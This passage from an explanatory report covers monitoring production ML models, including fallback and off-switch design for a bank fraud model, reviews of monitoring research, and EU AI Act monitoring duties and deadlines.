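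The last resort is an off switch that stops the model from influencing any payment. The bank must still approve or refuse each payment, so someone has to decide beforehand how to do that without the model. If switching off the model sets every score to zero, the payment system may treat all payments as safe. Zero scores had the opposite effect in Cloudflare's old proxy, where they marked every visitor as a bot. A missing score should therefore be clearly different from a low one.

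### When automatic action is worth the risk

An automatic response saves time in a real failure but does harm after a false alarm. Suppose the fraud model normally gets 5 percent of payments wrong and the fallback rule gets 8 percent wrong. If a false alarm causes the rule to replace the model for two hours, the rule handles about 830 payments and makes about 25 more errors than the model would have.

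Let q be the probability that an alarm is real, and let b be the error rate of the broken model. If the fallback runs for the same time in either case, switching reduces the expected number of errors when

q(b − 8%) > (1 − q)(8% − 5%).

If a failure raises the error rate to 50 percent, switching to the fallback is worthwhile when q is above about 7 percent. If it raises the rate to only 10 percent, q has to exceed 60 percent, because the fallback is barely better than the broken model.

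The illustrative test sheet shows three false alarms in 30 days, or about 36 a year. If the bank also has four real failures a year and detects them all, 10 percent of its alarms are real. At that rate, automatic switching makes sense for signs of a severe failure, such as a constant score, but a person should look at milder alarms first. The calculation assigns the same cost to every error, so a bank that loses far more from a missed fraud than from a blocked payment would need different weights.

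Automatic retraining also risks a second failure, because a model retrained after the switch to cents could learn to expect cents and would then fail when the upstream team returned to euros. Any automatic response also needs a limit, such as one change of model version followed by a call to an engineer. Without a limit, a noisy alarm could make the system alternate repeatedly between versions.

Naveed and colleagues suggest introducing automation in steps. The program at first only recommends actions, then acts with a person's approval, and acts alone only after its choices have proved correct. They found that published responses are mainly retraining and filters that block unacceptable output, and that little has been published on choosing a response to fit the cause.

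### What reviews of monitoring practice found

Naveed and colleagues searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 results from Google. They selected 94 sources from 7,186 results and a search of references and citations. Of these, 37 were academic and 57 were "grey" literature, mostly the websites of monitoring tools. They included only monitoring approaches that showed some connection with real use.

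Even so, the evidence that the tools work is thin. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. None covers the whole system, from incoming data to the effect on the business. The table shows how many sources report each of four common problems and how many address at least part of it.

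| Problem | Sources that report it | Sources that address part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause across several components | 31 | A few |
| Unclear ownership and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Poor alerts and badly set thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Missing or late outcomes | 15 | 8 |

These counts measure how often sources mention a problem, not how many organisations have it. Companies that sell monitoring tools have a reason to emphasise the problems they claim their products solve. But the review includes eight interview studies with 126 participants in total and seven surveys with 720, so the reports of these problems don't come only from advertising.

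False and repeated alerts remain an open problem, although more sources address poor alerts than report them. Many tools let a team set a threshold, but few help it choose one. When outcomes are missing, tools offer substitute measures such as drift scores, but the review lists their reliability as unresolved. Only two sources monitor concept drift.

Leest and colleagues reviewed 94 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2009 and 2024, that use context, meaning information beyond a model's inputs, predictions and true outcomes. Their account of practical problems comes from earlier interviews and case studies. Two-sample tests raise too many alarms when used without knowledge of what is normal in a particular business. That knowledge is often scattered across chat messages, personal notes and outdated documents, so it can be lost when an engineer leaves.

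Few of the studies use the kinds of context that would help most after a sudden failure. Five use substitute assessments, often by asking an expert to judge selected predictions. Four use notices of changes in upstream systems, and three trace data back through the steps that produced them. Companies may use such context more often than researchers write about it, since routine work like reading a message from the database team is rarely published.

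Unclear ownership is probably the easiest of these problems to start fixing. For each alarm, the bank can write down who investigates it, who may switch off the model, and who covers for them at night. A rehearsal with an injected fault would show whether those people can carry out their roles.

### The legal duty in the European Union

Article 72 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that developed them, to set up and document post-market monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks. Providers must follow a written plan and actively and systematically collect and analyse data on each AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies with the Act.

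High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the duty would probably not apply to the bank's model. It could apply to many of the hospital models. A hospital that uses a high-risk system also has its own duty to monitor the system and tell the provider about serious problems.

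The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The amendments delayed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site. The new dates are therefore 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

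It is less clear whether those dates also apply to the monitoring duty. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying from 2 August 2026 for products under Section A of Annex I. This may be because the Act places monitoring in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements. But a duty that covers only high-risk systems may have little effect before the rules that define them apply. While the dates remain unsettled, a maker of medical AI can't safely assume it has until 2028 to prepare.

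Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Commission had also proposed removing the requirement for a harmonised monitoring plan. Such a plan would standardise the paperwork but would not by itself make alarms faster.

Article 72 sets no maximum detection time, required detection rate or limit on false alarms. Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, generally 15 days after the provider or the user organisation becomes aware of one. The period starts only then, so it doesn't limit how long a silent failure can go undetected.
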